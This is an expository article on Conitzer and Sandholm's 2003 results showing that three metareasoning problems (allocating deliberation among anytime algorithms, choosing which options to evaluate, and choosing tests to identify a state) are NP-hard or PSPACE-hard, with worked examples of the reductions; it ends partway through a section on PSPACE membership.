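# Conitzer and Sandholm on the computational complexity of metareasoning

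## Why choosing what to think about is a computational problem

Metareasoning is reasoning about which deliberation or information-gathering steps to take. An agent needs it when it must act before finishing all the thinking that might improve its action. For example, an emergency manager watching a tornado approach may have simulations that estimate the damage to each city but no time to run them all before ordering evacuations. The manager has to choose which to run, and choosing well also takes thought. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied how much computation this choice requires. They formulated three versions of it as mathematical problems and proved that each is computationally hard.

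An agent that runs out of time before it runs out of useful calculations will generally fall short of perfect rationality. This condition is called bounded rationality, and research on it goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Conitzer and Sandholm note that most of this research has been descriptive, with psychologists and economists studying how agents, especially humans, cope with their limits. A smaller body of normative work concerns how an agent should deliberate when it cannot deliberate about everything. Anyone who builds an artificial agent faces this normative question, because the program needs some rule for spending its time. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard for such rules in 1952. His "Type I" rationality means obeying the axioms of decision theory however much calculation that requires, while "Type II" rationality takes into account the time and computation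 that reasoning uses.

*Metareasoning: A Manifesto* (Cox and Raja, 2008) usefully separates three levels of activity. At the ground level, the agent acts in its environment. At the object level, it reasons about how to act. At the meta-level, it reasons about the object-level reasoning and decides how much of it to do and of what kind. *Review of Metareasoning* observes that chess programs fit this scheme well. Moves on the board belong to the ground level, evaluating possible continuations to the object level, and deciding which continuations to search more deeply to the meta-level. Being selective can make up for a large disadvantage in speed. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, it evaluated 200 million positions per second and Kasparov about three, according to figures cited in *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017).

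The most basic meta-level decision is whether to act now or think further. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes observe in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* that most existing methods control only how long an agent thinks before it starts to act. Conitzer and Sandholm study the richer problem of choosing what the agent should think about.

### What a computation is worth

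Decision theory offers a natural way to price a piece of thinking. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the resulting decision minus the cost of computing. If *U(b)* is the expected value of the best action under the agent's current beliefs *b*, and *b′* stands for its beliefs after the computation, then a computation *c* that the agent will follow immediately with action has the value

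E[*U(b′)*] − *U(b)* − cost(*c*).

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 60 or a risky one worth 100 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. If it acts at once, it takes the safe option and gets 60. If it first runs a computation that reveals how the risky option would turn out, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, a gain of 16. If running the computation reduces the payoff by 5, the net gain is 11. If it reduces the payoff by 20, the agent loses 4 on net and should skip the computation.

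Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied this accounting to a hypothetical medical case. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer assistant has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, she risks cardiac arrest. If she is not in respiratory failure but is put on the ventilator, weaning her off it may take a long time and expose her to pneumonia. The ventilator becomes the right recommendation once the probability of respiratory failure passes some threshold. The program gradually narrows its estimate of that probability, but delay makes treatment less useful to a patient who needs it. It should stop and make a recommendation once the expected benefit of narrowing the estimate further drops below the expected harm from the delay.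 Further calculation has no value here if it cannot move the estimate across the threshold, even if it makes the estimate more precise.

The choice becomes harder when the value of one computation depends on which others the agent will run. In a modified version of the example, the risky option yields 100 only if two independent conditions both hold, each with probability one half, so its expected value is 25. If the agent checks one condition and it holds, the expected value rises to 50. This is still below the safe 60, so a single check can never change the decision, and its value on its own is zero or less. Making both checks raises the agent's expected payoff to 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70. If each check reduces the payoff by 2 and the agent makes the second only when the first succeeds, the average reduction is 3, leaving a net gain of 7 over the safe option. Callaway and colleagues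 describe the same effect in the tornado case, where one simulation may be too noisy to show that a city can safely skip evacuation, while two or more might suffice. They therefore define the value of a computation to include what the agent gains and loses by continuing optimally afterwards.

An agent that evaluates computations one at a time can miss such combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly. There are 847,660,528 ways to pick ten computations out of forty, and that counts only fixed lists. The best plan is often a policy, which chooses each step based on the results so far, such as "make the second check only if the first succeeds".

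Conitzer and Sandholm simplify the problem by giving the agent a deliberation budget, a fixed number of steps of thinking or testing that it can take before it must act. Steps within the budget carry no penalty, so the agent only has to use the budget as well as it can.

### Algorithms that give better answers with time

To plan its thinking, an agent needs some idea of what a given amount of thinking will produce. Much work on metareasoning bases this on anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready at any moment and usually a better one the longer they run. A route planner, for example, may start with a passable route and keep improving it.

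The performance profile of such an algorithm is a function *f*, where *f(t)* is the quality of the answer after time *t*. Suppose a route planner saves 10 units of fuel after one hour, 16 after two and 19 after three, so the successive hours add 10, 6 and 3. If the agent values an hour of computing time at 5 units of fuel, it should stop after the second hour, because the third adds only 3. This calculation is trivial with one task and a known profile. It becomes harder when several tasks share the same computer, because time spent on one task is unavailable to the others. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed the control problems that arise when a system combines several anytime algorithms.

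Real profiles are uncertain, so a designer typically collects statistics from past runs. More sophisticated systems adjust the forecast to features of the task or to the progress made so far. Each refinement improves the forecast but also gives the meta-level more to process.

This kind of control is useful only if it takes little computation. An agent that has sixty seconds to think and spends fifty deciding how to use them has only ten left for the problem itself. Horvitz and colleagues already warned that computing the value of computation in real time can carry significant overhead, and suggested working out control strategies in advance where the overhead would cancel the gains. Adding another layer of control doesn't help, because that layer needs controlling too. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) describe this regress in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*.

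By 2003, AI researchers had studied decision-theoretic control of deliberation for about fifteen years. They widely acknowledged the worry that this control could itself take too much computation, but few theorems addressed it. Theorems were needed because slow running times in an experiment are evidence only about the method tested, and somebody may find a faster one. A hardness theorem applies to every possible algorithm for a problem, including those not yet invented.

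### How complexity theorists measure hardness

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. It deals mainly with decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. One example, which Conitzer and Sandholm use in their proofs, is KNAPSACK. The input is a list of items, each with a cost and a value, plus a spending limit and a target value. The question is whether some set of the items has a total cost within the limit and a total value that reaches the target. The yes-or-no form loses little, because someone with a fast method for answering the question can also find the highest reachable value by trying a target in the middle of the possible range, discarding the half that the answer rules out, and repeating.

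An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the decision problems that such algorithms solve, and theorists use it as their working definition of "fast". Trying every set of items does not run in polynomial time, because each added item doubles the number of sets to check. Sixty items form about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ sets, which would take a computer that checks a billion sets per second more than 36 years. Faster methods for KNAPSACK exist, but nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time on every input.

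Checking a proposed answer to KNAPSACK is easy by comparison, because it only requires adding up the costs and values and comparing the totals with the limit and the target. KNAPSACK is therefore in NP, the class of decision problems where every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can verify in polynomial time. NP includes every problem in P, and the P versus NP question is whether it includes any others.

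Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another that preserve the answer. One instance of the SUBSET-SUM problem is whether some of the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 15 add up to exactly 20. It becomes a KNAPSACK problem if each number is turned into an item whose cost and value both equal that number, and the spending limit and target value are both set to 20. A set of items that costs at most 20 and is worth at least 20 must total exactly 20, so the two problems have the same answer (yes, since 4 + 7 + 9 = 20). The same translation works for any list of numbers, so a fast algorithm for KNAPSACK would also give a fast algorithm for SUBSET-SUM. KNAPSACK is therefore at least as hard as SUBSET-SUM. To prove a new problem hard, one translates a known hard problem into the new one, not the other way around.

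A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. KNAPSACK is NP-complete, so reducing it to a metareasoning problem proves that the metareasoning problem is NP-hard. If a special case of a problem is NP-hard, so is the general problem, because any algorithm for the general problem must also solve the special case. This is why Conitzer and Sandholm use simple models. A hardness proof for an agent that can perfectly forecast how its algorithms will perform also applies to any richer model that allows perfect forecasts.

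Some problems seem to be harder than anything in NP, and planning under uncertainty is a common source of them. Suppose an agent will run thirty tests, each with two possible results, and can choose each test based on the earlier results. Its policy has to cover about a billion possible histories. The obvious way to prove that a good enough policy exists is to write one out in full, but it would be far too long to check quickly. Memory is less of an obstacle, because a computer can work through the histories one at a time and reuse the same storage. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and a problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it.

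None of this proves that fast algorithms do not exist. An NP-hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct on every input only if P and NP differ. If they were equal, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the question is still open. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), from 28 November, lists it among the major unsolved problems. On the same day, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of unpublished AI breakthroughs in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but they also treated P versus NP as unsolved.

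A PSPACE-hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm under the weaker assumption that P differs from PSPACE. If P differs from NP, it also differs from PSPACE, because PSPACE includes NP. Researchers have long been unable to prove the weaker assumption too. It could be true even if P equalled NP, so a PSPACE-hard problem might have no polynomial-time algorithm even if every NP-complete problem had one.

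### The 2003 paper

Conitzer and Sandholm, then both in Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, published their results at the 2003 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Conitzer later returned to the subject in a chapter, "Metareasoning as a Formal Computational Problem", in the MIT Press volume *Metareasoning: Thinking about Thinking* (2011).

The first of the three problems, PERFORMANCE-PROFILES, is to divide a deliberation budget among several tasks that each have their own anytime algorithm. It is NP-complete even if the agent knows every performance profile exactly. In ACTION-EVALUATION, the agent can examine only some of its options before it picks one, and must decide which to examine first. This is NP-hard even when examining an option takes a single step. The third problem, STATE-DISAMBIGUATION, is to choose a limited number of tests to identify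 the state of the world. It is NP-hard when the state determines the result of every test, and PSPACE-hard in general. Conitzer and Sandholm considered the PSPACE-hardness result the most significant in the paper.

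## Dividing a limited budget among problems and among options

Conitzer and Sandholm proved PERFORMANCE-PROFILES and ACTION-EVALUATION hard by translating KNAPSACK into each of them. KNAPSACK is the problem of deciding whether some set of items costs at most *C* in total and is worth at least *V*, where all costs and values are positive whole numbers.

One small instance is enough to follow both proofs. The first item costs 2 and is worth 3, the second costs 3 and is worth 4, and the third costs 4 and is worth 5. The spending limit *C* is 5, which buys any single item or the first two together, so the highest reachable value is 3 + 4 = 7. The answer is therefore yes if the target *V* is 7 and no if it is 8.

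### Dividing time among tasks

Conitzer and Sandholm introduce PERFORMANCE-PROFILES with the example of a newspaper company that delivers in three cities. The company has the next day's orders by midnight and must give each city's trucks their routes by 5 a.m. It has default routes for every city and an anytime algorithm that can improve them, but it can work on only one city at a time. Solution quality is measured by the saving over the default routes. With the profiles in the example, the company can save at most 2.5 in five hours, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. If the deadline were 6 a.m., it could save 4 by spending all six hours on the third city. An extra hour can therefore change the whole plan, so the company cannot simply add to the best five-hour plan.

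The formal problem has as its input a list of performance profiles *f*₁, …, *fₘ*, a deliberation budget of *N* steps and a target *K*. No profile ever falls as time increases, and none is negative. The question is whether the agent can give *N*₁ steps to the first task, *N*₂ to the second and so on, using at most *N* steps in all, so that

*f*₁(*N*₁) + *f*₂(*N*₂) + … + *fₘ*(*Nₘ*) ≥ *K*.

This problem is NP-complete (Theorem 1). It is in NP because a proposed division of the budget is a list of *m* numbers that can be checked with a few additions. To prove NP-hardness, Conitzer and Sandholm turn each KNAPSACK item into a task. For an item with cost *c* and value *v*, the task's profile stays at zero for the first *c* steps, rises by one unit per step for the next *v* steps, and then stays at *v*. They set the budget *N* to *C* + *V* and the target *K* to *V*.

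To gain *V* units of quality, the agent must spend *V* steps on the rising parts of the profiles, which leaves *C* steps for the flat starts. It therefore needs a set of tasks whose flat starts take at most *C* steps in total and whose maximum qualities add up to at least *V*. Finding such a set is the original KNAPSACK problem. If those maximums add up to more than *V*, the agent stops some of the tasks early.

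In the example with *V* = 7, the agent has 12 steps. It spends 5 on the first task, of which 2 go on the flat start and 3 earn quality, and 7 on the second, of which 3 go on the flat start and 4 earn quality. The total is 3 + 4 = 7, as required. With *V* = 8 it has 13 steps and needs 8 units, but cannot get them:

- The first and second tasks can never yield more than 7 between them.
- The first and third could yield 8, but their flat starts take 6 steps and leave only 7.
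- The second and third have flat starts of 7 steps, which leaves 6.
- All three together have flat starts of 9 steps, which leaves 4.

The agent in this proof knows in advance exactly what every step of computation will achieve. Conitzer and Sandholm call this assumption unrealistic, but it makes the theorem more informative by showing that better forecasting would not remove the difficulty. The agent would still have to work out which tasks fit together within the budget.

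The proof gives each task its own profile, which one might object to because statistics from past runs yield a single average profile. Conitzer and Sandholm reply that a system must tailor its predictions to each task to control deliberation in the fully normative sense.

The proof also depends on the flat starts, which are realistic because many algorithms have a setup phase during which their answer does not improve. But if returns diminish from the first step in every task, a polynomial-time method exists. KNAPSACK is hard only when its costs and values can be very large, so Theorem 1 does not rule out methods that are fast when the budget is a modest number of steps.

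### Choosing which option to examine

In PERFORMANCE-PROFILES, every task adds to the total. In ACTION-EVALUATION, the agent chooses only one option, so examining an option helps only if the result might change that choice. The agent also does not know in advance what it will find.

Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig for metal at one of three sites. Digging where there is no metal is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1 because it saves the cost of digging. The robot has 5 units of time for tests.

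| Metal at the site | Prior probability | Payoff if the robot digs and finds it | Time the test takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

The silver and copper tests are always right. The gold test is right with probability 14/15, whether or not there is gold. It is positive with probability 7/40, and by Bayes' rule a positive result raises the probability of gold from 1/8 to 2/3. Digging there is then worth 5 × 2/3 = 10/3 on average.

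All three tests would take 7 units of time, so the robot can run only two. The best policy is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot can get 3. Copper is worth only 2, so a copper test could no longer change its choice, but gold would be worth 10/3 after a positive test. Testing for gold therefore raises the expected payoff to 3 + 7/40 × 1/3 ≈ 3.058. If there is no silver, the robot's fallback is worth 1. A copper test then raises the expected payoff to 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5, while a gold test would raise it to only about 1.408. Since silver is present half the time, the policy's expected payoff is about 2.279.

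The best policy that starts with copper is worth 2.25, and the best one that starts with gold is worth about 2.233. A robot that had to choose both tests in advance could get at most 2.25, by testing silver and copper, so choosing the second test after seeing the first result adds about 0.029.

In the general problem, Conitzer and Sandholm describe each option by an evaluation tree. The root represents the option before any examination. Each node where examination can continue has a cost for the next step, and each branch from it has a probability. Each leaf has a value, which is what the option is worth if the examination ends there. The value of any other node is the average of the values of the nodes directly below it, weighted by their probabilities. The tree for the gold site has a root worth 5/8 and two leaves, one worth 10/3 with probability 7/40 and one worth 5/99 with probability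 33/40. A deeper tree describes an option that can be examined more than once.

The steps can also be computations rather than physical tests, as long as updating the agent's estimates takes little computation compared with the steps themselves. In either case, the agent chooses only whether to examine an option further, not how to examine it.

An instance of ACTION-EVALUATION consists of a budget *N* and several such trees, whose results are independent. When the agent stops examining, it takes the option with the highest current value. The problem is to decide whether some optimal policy takes its first step on option 1. For the robot, the answer is yes if option 1 is the silver site and no if it is the gold or copper site.

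Conitzer and Sandholm ask only about the first step because a complete policy can be exponentially long, and requiring the agent to write one out would make the problem hard simply because of the answer's length. The agent also needs only the first step at any given moment. If it had a fast method for answering this question, it could check each option in turn, take a step for which the answer is yes, observe the result, and repeat the process with the remaining trees and budget.

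An agent cannot avoid the search by scoring each option separately and examining the one with the highest score. Madani, Lizotte and Greiner (2004) show this in *Active Model Selection* with an example about coins. The agent has a limited number of flips, after which it must pick the coin that seems most likely to land heads. Initially it considers every possible bias equally likely.

Suppose one flip remains and there are two coins. The agent has never flipped the first, so it estimates the chance of heads at 1/2. The second has landed heads four times and tails twice, so the agent estimates its chance of heads at 5/8. The agent should flip the first coin, because heads would raise the estimate for that coin to 2/3 and change the agent's choice. Flipping the second coin cannot change the choice, since even tails would leave the estimate for that coin at 5/9, still above 1/2.

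If the agent also has a third coin that has landed heads sixteen times and tails eight times, that coin's estimate is 17/26, or about 0.654. Flipping the third coin cannot change the agent's choice. Heads on either of the other coins would raise that coin's estimate to 2/3, enough to overtake the third. The second coin is more likely to land heads than the first, so the agent should now flip the second. If each coin's score depended only on that coin, adding a third coin could not change the order of the first two.

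### Why one test per option is already hard

ACTION-EVALUATION is NP-hard even if each option has at most one test, each test has two possible results, and every final value is −1, 0 or 1 (Theorem 2). The tests can still differ in cost, which the proof uses to represent the costs of the KNAPSACK items.

The reduction creates one option for each item, plus three more. An option with a test is either good, with value 1, or bad, with value −1. For *m* items whose values add up to *S*, Conitzer and Sandholm define two small probabilities, *δ* = 1/(16*mS*²) and *ε* = 2*δS*. An item with value *v* becomes an option that is good with probability *δv*, and its test has the same cost as the item. In the example, *m* is 3 and *S* is 12, so *δ* = 1/6912 and *ε* = 24/6912 = 1/288, and the budget is *C* + 1 = 6.

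| Option | Cost of the test | Probability that the option is good |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 24/6912 |
| Option 2 | 6 | (1 − 1/288)³ × (24 + *V*)/6912 |
| Option 3 | No test | Always worth 0 |
| First item | 2 | 3/6912 |
| Second item | 3 | 4/6912 |
| Third item | 4 | 5/6912 |

An untested option is almost certainly bad, with an expected value close to −1, so if no test finds a good option, the agent takes option 3 and gets 0. If a test finds a good option, the agent takes it and gets 1. The expected payoff of a policy is therefore the probability that it finds a good option. This probability depends on the set of options the agent would test if every result were bad, not on the order of testing.

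Testing option 2 uses up the whole budget, so the agent must either test option 2 alone or divide the budget among the others. If it divides the budget, it should test option 1, because no test uses less of the budget and option 1 is more likely to be good than all the item options put together. That leaves 5 units for testing items, which is the capacity in the KNAPSACK instance.

With *V* = 7, the agent can test option 1 and the first two items for 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units. The probability of finding a good option is

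1 − (1 − 24/6912)(1 − 3/6912)(1 − 4/6912) ≈ 0.4481%.

Testing option 2 alone succeeds with probability 0.4438%, compared with 0.4481% for the best alternative, so starting with option 1 is optimal and the answer is yes. With *V* = 8, only option 2 changes, and its probability of success rises to 0.4582%. No set of items within the agent's budget is worth more than 7, so the best alternative stays at 0.4481%. The agent should now start with option 2, and the answer is no. Anyone who could reliably identify the right first step could therefore tell whether the KNAPSACK target is reachable.

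For this to work on every instance, the probability of success must closely track the total value of the tested items. The probability that at least one tested option is good is slightly less than the sum of the individual probabilities, because two options may both be good. Conitzer and Sandholm chose *δ* and *ε* small enough that this overlap never outweighs a difference of one unit of value.

If some set of items within the budget has total value at least *V*, the agent can test option 1 together with that set. The probability that exactly one of these options is good is at least (1 − *ε*)*ᵐ*(*ε* + *δV*), which is option 2's probability, so starting with option 1 is at least as good. If no such set exists, every set within the budget has total value at most *V* − 1, so starting with option 1 succeeds with probability at most *ε* + *δ*(*V* − 1). Option 2's probability is at most *δ*/2 below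 *ε* + *δV*, so option 2 is strictly better.

In these examples, taking the wrong first step reduces the expected payoff by only about 1% when *V* = 7 (testing option 2) and about 2% when *V* = 8 (starting with option 1). Theorem 2 shows that finding an exactly optimal first step is hard, but it doesn't show how closely a fast method can approach the optimum.

### How hard the general problem is

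In the proof of Theorem 2, choosing a policy means choosing which options to test. In the general problem, the best second step can depend on the first result, as it does for the robot, and examining one option can take many stages. Conitzer and Sandholm did not prove that the general problem is in NP, and they suggested that it might be PSPACE-complete.

ACTION-EVALUATION is hard to place in NP for two reasons. First, a policy may be too long to serve as short evidence for a yes answer. *Adaptive Uncertainty Resolution in Bayesian Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2008) notes the same difficulty for a related family of problems, where the tree that describes the best policy may be too large. Second, Conitzer and Sandholm phrase the question in terms of optimal policies, and even a policy with a short description does not by itself show that no other policy is better. This second difficulty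 does not arise in PERFORMANCE-PROFILES, which specifies a target, so a division of the budget that reaches it proves the answer is yes.

Membership in PSPACE is easier to prove. Each step moves the agent one level down a tree that the input lists in full, so a sequence of steps can't be longer than the combined depth of the trees, and polynomial memory is enough to go through the sequences one at a time. Madani and colleagues likewise place their coins problem in PSPACE, provided the budget is at most polynomial in the number of coins. They too ask only for the best first step, and prove the problem NP-hard by a reduction from KNAPSACK. Their proof uses flips that differ in cost and coins that either always or never land heads, so one flip reveals everything about a coin. Guha and Munagala (2008), in *Sequential Design of Experiments via Linear Programming*, also report NP-hardness for a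 version of budgeted exploration in which a single trial is fully informative.

Madani and colleagues left open whether their problem is still NP-hard when every flip costs the same. The KNAPSACK reduction is hard to adapt to this case. Replacing a test that costs *c* with a chain of *c* one-unit steps, of which only the last is informative, can make the chain far too long for a fast reduction, because hard KNAPSACK instances can have costs with many digits. A thirty-digit cost would need at least 10²⁹ steps.

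In a related problem, the agent pays a price for each inspection instead of drawing on a fixed budget, and may also take an option without inspecting it. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) showed that this problem is NP-hard. The problem is also in NP, because some optimal policy has a short description. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, showed that an optimal policy needs only two predetermined orders of inspection and switches between them at most once.

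In stochastic knapsack, an agent packs items whose sizes and rewards are uncertain. This problem is PSPACE-hard if an item's size and reward can be correlated, according to *Correlated Stochastic Knapsack with a Submodular Objective* (2022). That result does not settle the complexity of ACTION-EVALUATION, because the rewards of all packed items add up in stochastic knapsack, while an agent in ACTION-EVALUATION receives only the value of the option it finally picks.

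The exact complexity of the general problem appears to be open. Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, studies the version in which every test uses one unit of the budget and the agent picks a single option at the end. Standard dynamic programming generally takes exponential time on this version, and Guha reports that nobody knows an exact algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the combined size of the options' descriptions.

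## Choosing tests to identify the state of the world

In ACTION-EVALUATION, an agent decides which options to examine but has only one way of examining each. In STATE-DISAMBIGUATION, the agent is trying to identify only the state of the world, and it chooses among several tests that might reveal it. The tests can be physical measurements or computations, such as processing an image or combining readings from several sensors.

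### A robot at a gap

Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot at the edge of the floor, facing a gap. The gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon, each with probability 1/3. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but either move destroys the robot if the gap is anything else. Walking away is worth 0, and the robot should do so unless it is certain what the gap is.

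The robot can run three yes-or-no tests. Some answers depend on details that the three states leave open, such as whether a staircase is indoors or outdoors. Where the table has "yes or no", each answer has probability 1/2.

| Test | Staircase | Hole | Canyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building test: is the robot inside a building? | Yes or no | No | No |
| Drop test: does a small item dropped into the gap make a sound? | Yes | Yes or no | No |
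| Detour test: can the robot walk around the gap? | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |

If the robot has time for one test, it should run the building test. A positive result proves that the gap is a staircase, so the expected payoff is 1/3 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/3. Neither of the other tests can identify the gap on its own.

With time for two tests, the robot should start with the drop test. If it hears the item land, the gap is not a canyon, and it should run the building test to look for proof of a staircase. If it hears nothing, the gap is not a staircase, and it should run the detour test, where a yes would leave only the hole. This policy identifies a staircase with probability 1/2 and a hole with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Its expected payoff is

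1/3 × 1/2 × 2 + 1/3 × 1/4 × 1 = 5/12.

Starting with the building test yields only 1/3, because after a "no" answer all three states remain possible and neither of the other tests can single one out. Starting with the detour test also yields 1/3. Whatever its answer, the best follow-up is the building test, which identifies a staircase half the time.

A robot that had to pick both tests in advance could get at most 1/3. Choosing the second test after seeing the first result raises this to 5/12, the same value as running all three tests.

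These figures assume that the robot runs each test at most once. If a repeated test gave a fresh random answer, running the building test twice would identify a staircase with probability 3/4 and be worth 1/2. Fresh answers would make little sense in the example, since a robot that is outdoors stays outdoors however often it checks.

### The formal problem

An instance of STATE-DISAMBIGUATION (Definition 5) consists of:

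- a list of possible states *θ*, each with a prior probability *p(θ)*;
- a utility *u(θ)* ≥ 0 for each state, which the agent receives if that is the true state and it ends up certain of this (without certainty it receives 0);
- a list of tests, which Conitzer and Sandholm call queries, where each possible answer is a set of states consistent with it;
- a deliberation budget of *N* tests and a target *G*.

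Every state is consistent with at least one answer to each test. If the true state is consistent with several, the agent receives one of them at random, with equal probabilities. It can then rule out every state that is inconsistent with the answer. The question is whether some policy that uses at most *N* tests achieves

Σ *p(θ) π(θ) u(θ)* ≥ *G*,

where the sum runs over all states and *π(θ)* is the probability that the policy identifies *θ* when it is the true state.

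This sum depends on *p(θ)* and *u(θ)* only through their product. Every instance is therefore equivalent to one with a uniform prior and to another in which every state has utility 1 (Theorem 5), so the hardness results also hold under either restriction.

The definition is simpler than many real situations, where an agent may benefit from partial knowledge, tests may differ in cost, and evidence may make a state less likely without ruling it out. Conitzer and Sandholm note that models with these features are at least as hard, because they include the basic problem as a special case.

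### When the state determines every answer

STATE-DISAMBIGUATION is NP-hard even if each state is consistent with only one answer to each test (Theorem 3). The proof is a reduction from SET-COVER, a standard NP-complete problem. The input to SET-COVER is a set of elements, a collection of subsets and a number *M*, and the question is whether some *M* of the subsets together contain every element. For example, if the elements are 1 to 4, the subsets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, and *M* = 2, the answer is yes because {1,2} and {3,4} together contain all four elements.

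Conitzer and Sandholm turn each element into a state and add one more state, *b*. All states are equally likely, so each has probability 1/5 in the example. Identifying *b* is worth 1, and identifying any other state is worth 0. Each subset becomes a test that reveals whether the true state belongs to it. The agent can run at most *M* tests (two here), and the target is the prior probability of *b* (1/5 here). To reach the target, the agent must identify *b* whenever it is the true state.

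If the true state is *b*, every test comes back negative and rules out the elements of its subset. Testing {1,2} and {3,4} leaves only *b*, so this policy reaches the target. Testing {1,2} and {2,3} would leave element 4 possible and earn nothing. If the third subset were {2,4} instead of {3,4}, every pair of tests would leave at least one element possible, and no policy could earn more than 0. The agent can therefore reach the target exactly when two of the subsets cover all the elements.

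Adapting to the results does not help the agent here, because a positive result proves that the state is not *b* and that nothing is left to gain.

This special case is also in NP, although Conitzer and Sandholm do not say so. If the state determines every answer, the agent follows a single path through its policy for each state. A policy for 100 states has at most 100 paths, so it is short enough to write out and check quickly.

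### When answers are random

With random answers, the same state can lead the agent along many different paths. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard (Theorem 4) by reduction from stochastic satisfiability. Papadimitriou introduced that problem in 1985 as a "game against nature" and proved it PSPACE-complete, as *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) recounts.

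The game uses a logical formula that holds if all its clauses hold. Each clause lists one or more conditions and holds if at least one is met. The agent sets the variable *x*₁ to true or false, a coin flip sets *y*₁, the agent sets *x*₂ after seeing *y*₁, another flip sets *y*₂, and so on. The question is whether the agent has a policy that makes the formula hold with probability at least 1/2.

A small game with two turns for the agent has these four clauses:

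- Clause A: *x*₁ is true.
- Clause B: *x*₂ is true or *y*₁ is true.
- Clause C: *x*₂ is false or *y*₁ is false.
- Clause D: *y*₂ is true.

The agent should set *x*₁ to true and later set *x*₂ to the opposite of *y*₁. Clauses A, B and C then hold for certain, and D holds with probability 1/2, so the answer is yes. If the agent had to set *x*₂ before seeing *y*₁, it would succeed with probability at most 1/4.

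The reduction creates a worthless state for each clause, a state *b* worth 1, and a triangular array of states each worth a very large amount *H*. For a game with two turns, the array has *v*₁₁ and *v*₁₂ in row 1 and *v*₂₂ in row 2. All eight states are equally likely, and the budget is two tests, one for each of the agent's turns.

Each of the agent's variables has two tests, one for setting it to true and one for setting it to false. If the true state is *b*, the "*x*₁ true" test has two equally likely answers. Both rule out every clause that contains "*x*₁ is true". One also rules out the clauses that contain "*y*₁ is true", and the other also rules out those that contain "*y*₁ is false". The agent's choice of test thus sets *x*₁, the random answer sets *y*₁, and the clauses ruled out are those that these settings satisfy.

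In the example, the agent starts with the "*x*₁ true" test, which rules out clause A. Suppose the answer corresponds to *y*₁ being true, which also rules out B. The agent then runs the "*x*₂ false" test, which rules out C. With probability 1/2, the answer also corresponds to *y*₂ being true and rules out D, so the agent knows the state is *b*. Otherwise D remains possible and the agent earns nothing. The probability of identifying *b* therefore equals the probability of winning the game.

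This works only if the agent takes its turns in order. Otherwise it could run both tests for *x*₁, which would amount to setting *x*₁ to both true and false, or run a test for *x*₂ before learning *y*₁. The array of high-utility states prevents either violation.

If the true state is in row *i* of the array, either test for *xᵢ* reveals the row but not the exact state. The agent can then check the states in that row one at a time, using tests that each detect a single array state. In a game with *n* turns, row *i* contains *n* − *i* + 1 states. An agent that tests *xᵢ* on turn *i* has *n* − *i* tests left, enough to check all but one of them and infer the last by elimination. If it tests *xᵢ* any later, it has too few tests left. In the example, an agent that started with a test for *x*₂ would have one test left, which could not both detect row 1 and distinguish *v*₁₁ from *v*₁₂.

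Conitzer and Sandholm make *H* large enough that such a failure would lose too much value. They multiply together the number of possible answers to each test, then double the result. The example has three tests for single array states, with two answers each, and four tests for variables, with four answers each. (The two answers not yet described reveal that the state is in row *i* or that it is a clause.) The product is 2³ × 4⁴ = 2,048, so *H* is 4,096.

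Every possible combination of answers has probability at least 1/2,048. A policy that misses an array state under even one combination therefore loses at least 1/8 × 4,096/2,048 = 1/4 in expected utility, while identifying *b* every time would gain only 1/8. The target is

*G* = (3 × 4,096 + 1/2)/8 = 1,536.0625.

To reach it, the agent must always identify all three array states and must identify *b* with probability at least 1/2. The first requirement forces the agent to take its turns in order.

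Randomness and adaptivity both contribute to this result. Without randomness, each state leads along one path and the problem is in NP. A policy that doesn't adapt is a short list of tests, although calculating its expected utility can still require summing over exponentially many combinations of answers. When an agent adapts to random answers, the state *b* alone can lead along 2ⁿ paths in a game with *n* turns, and the agent may need a different plan for each. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) notes the same effect in games against nature, where adding randomness makes some NP-complete problems PSPACE-complete.

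### Why polynomial memory is enough

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that STATE-DISAMBIGUATION is PSPACE-hard, but did not prove that it is in PSPACE. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows that the problem is in PSPACE if the budget *N* is at most polynomial in the length of the input. This condition holds if the agent can run each test only once.

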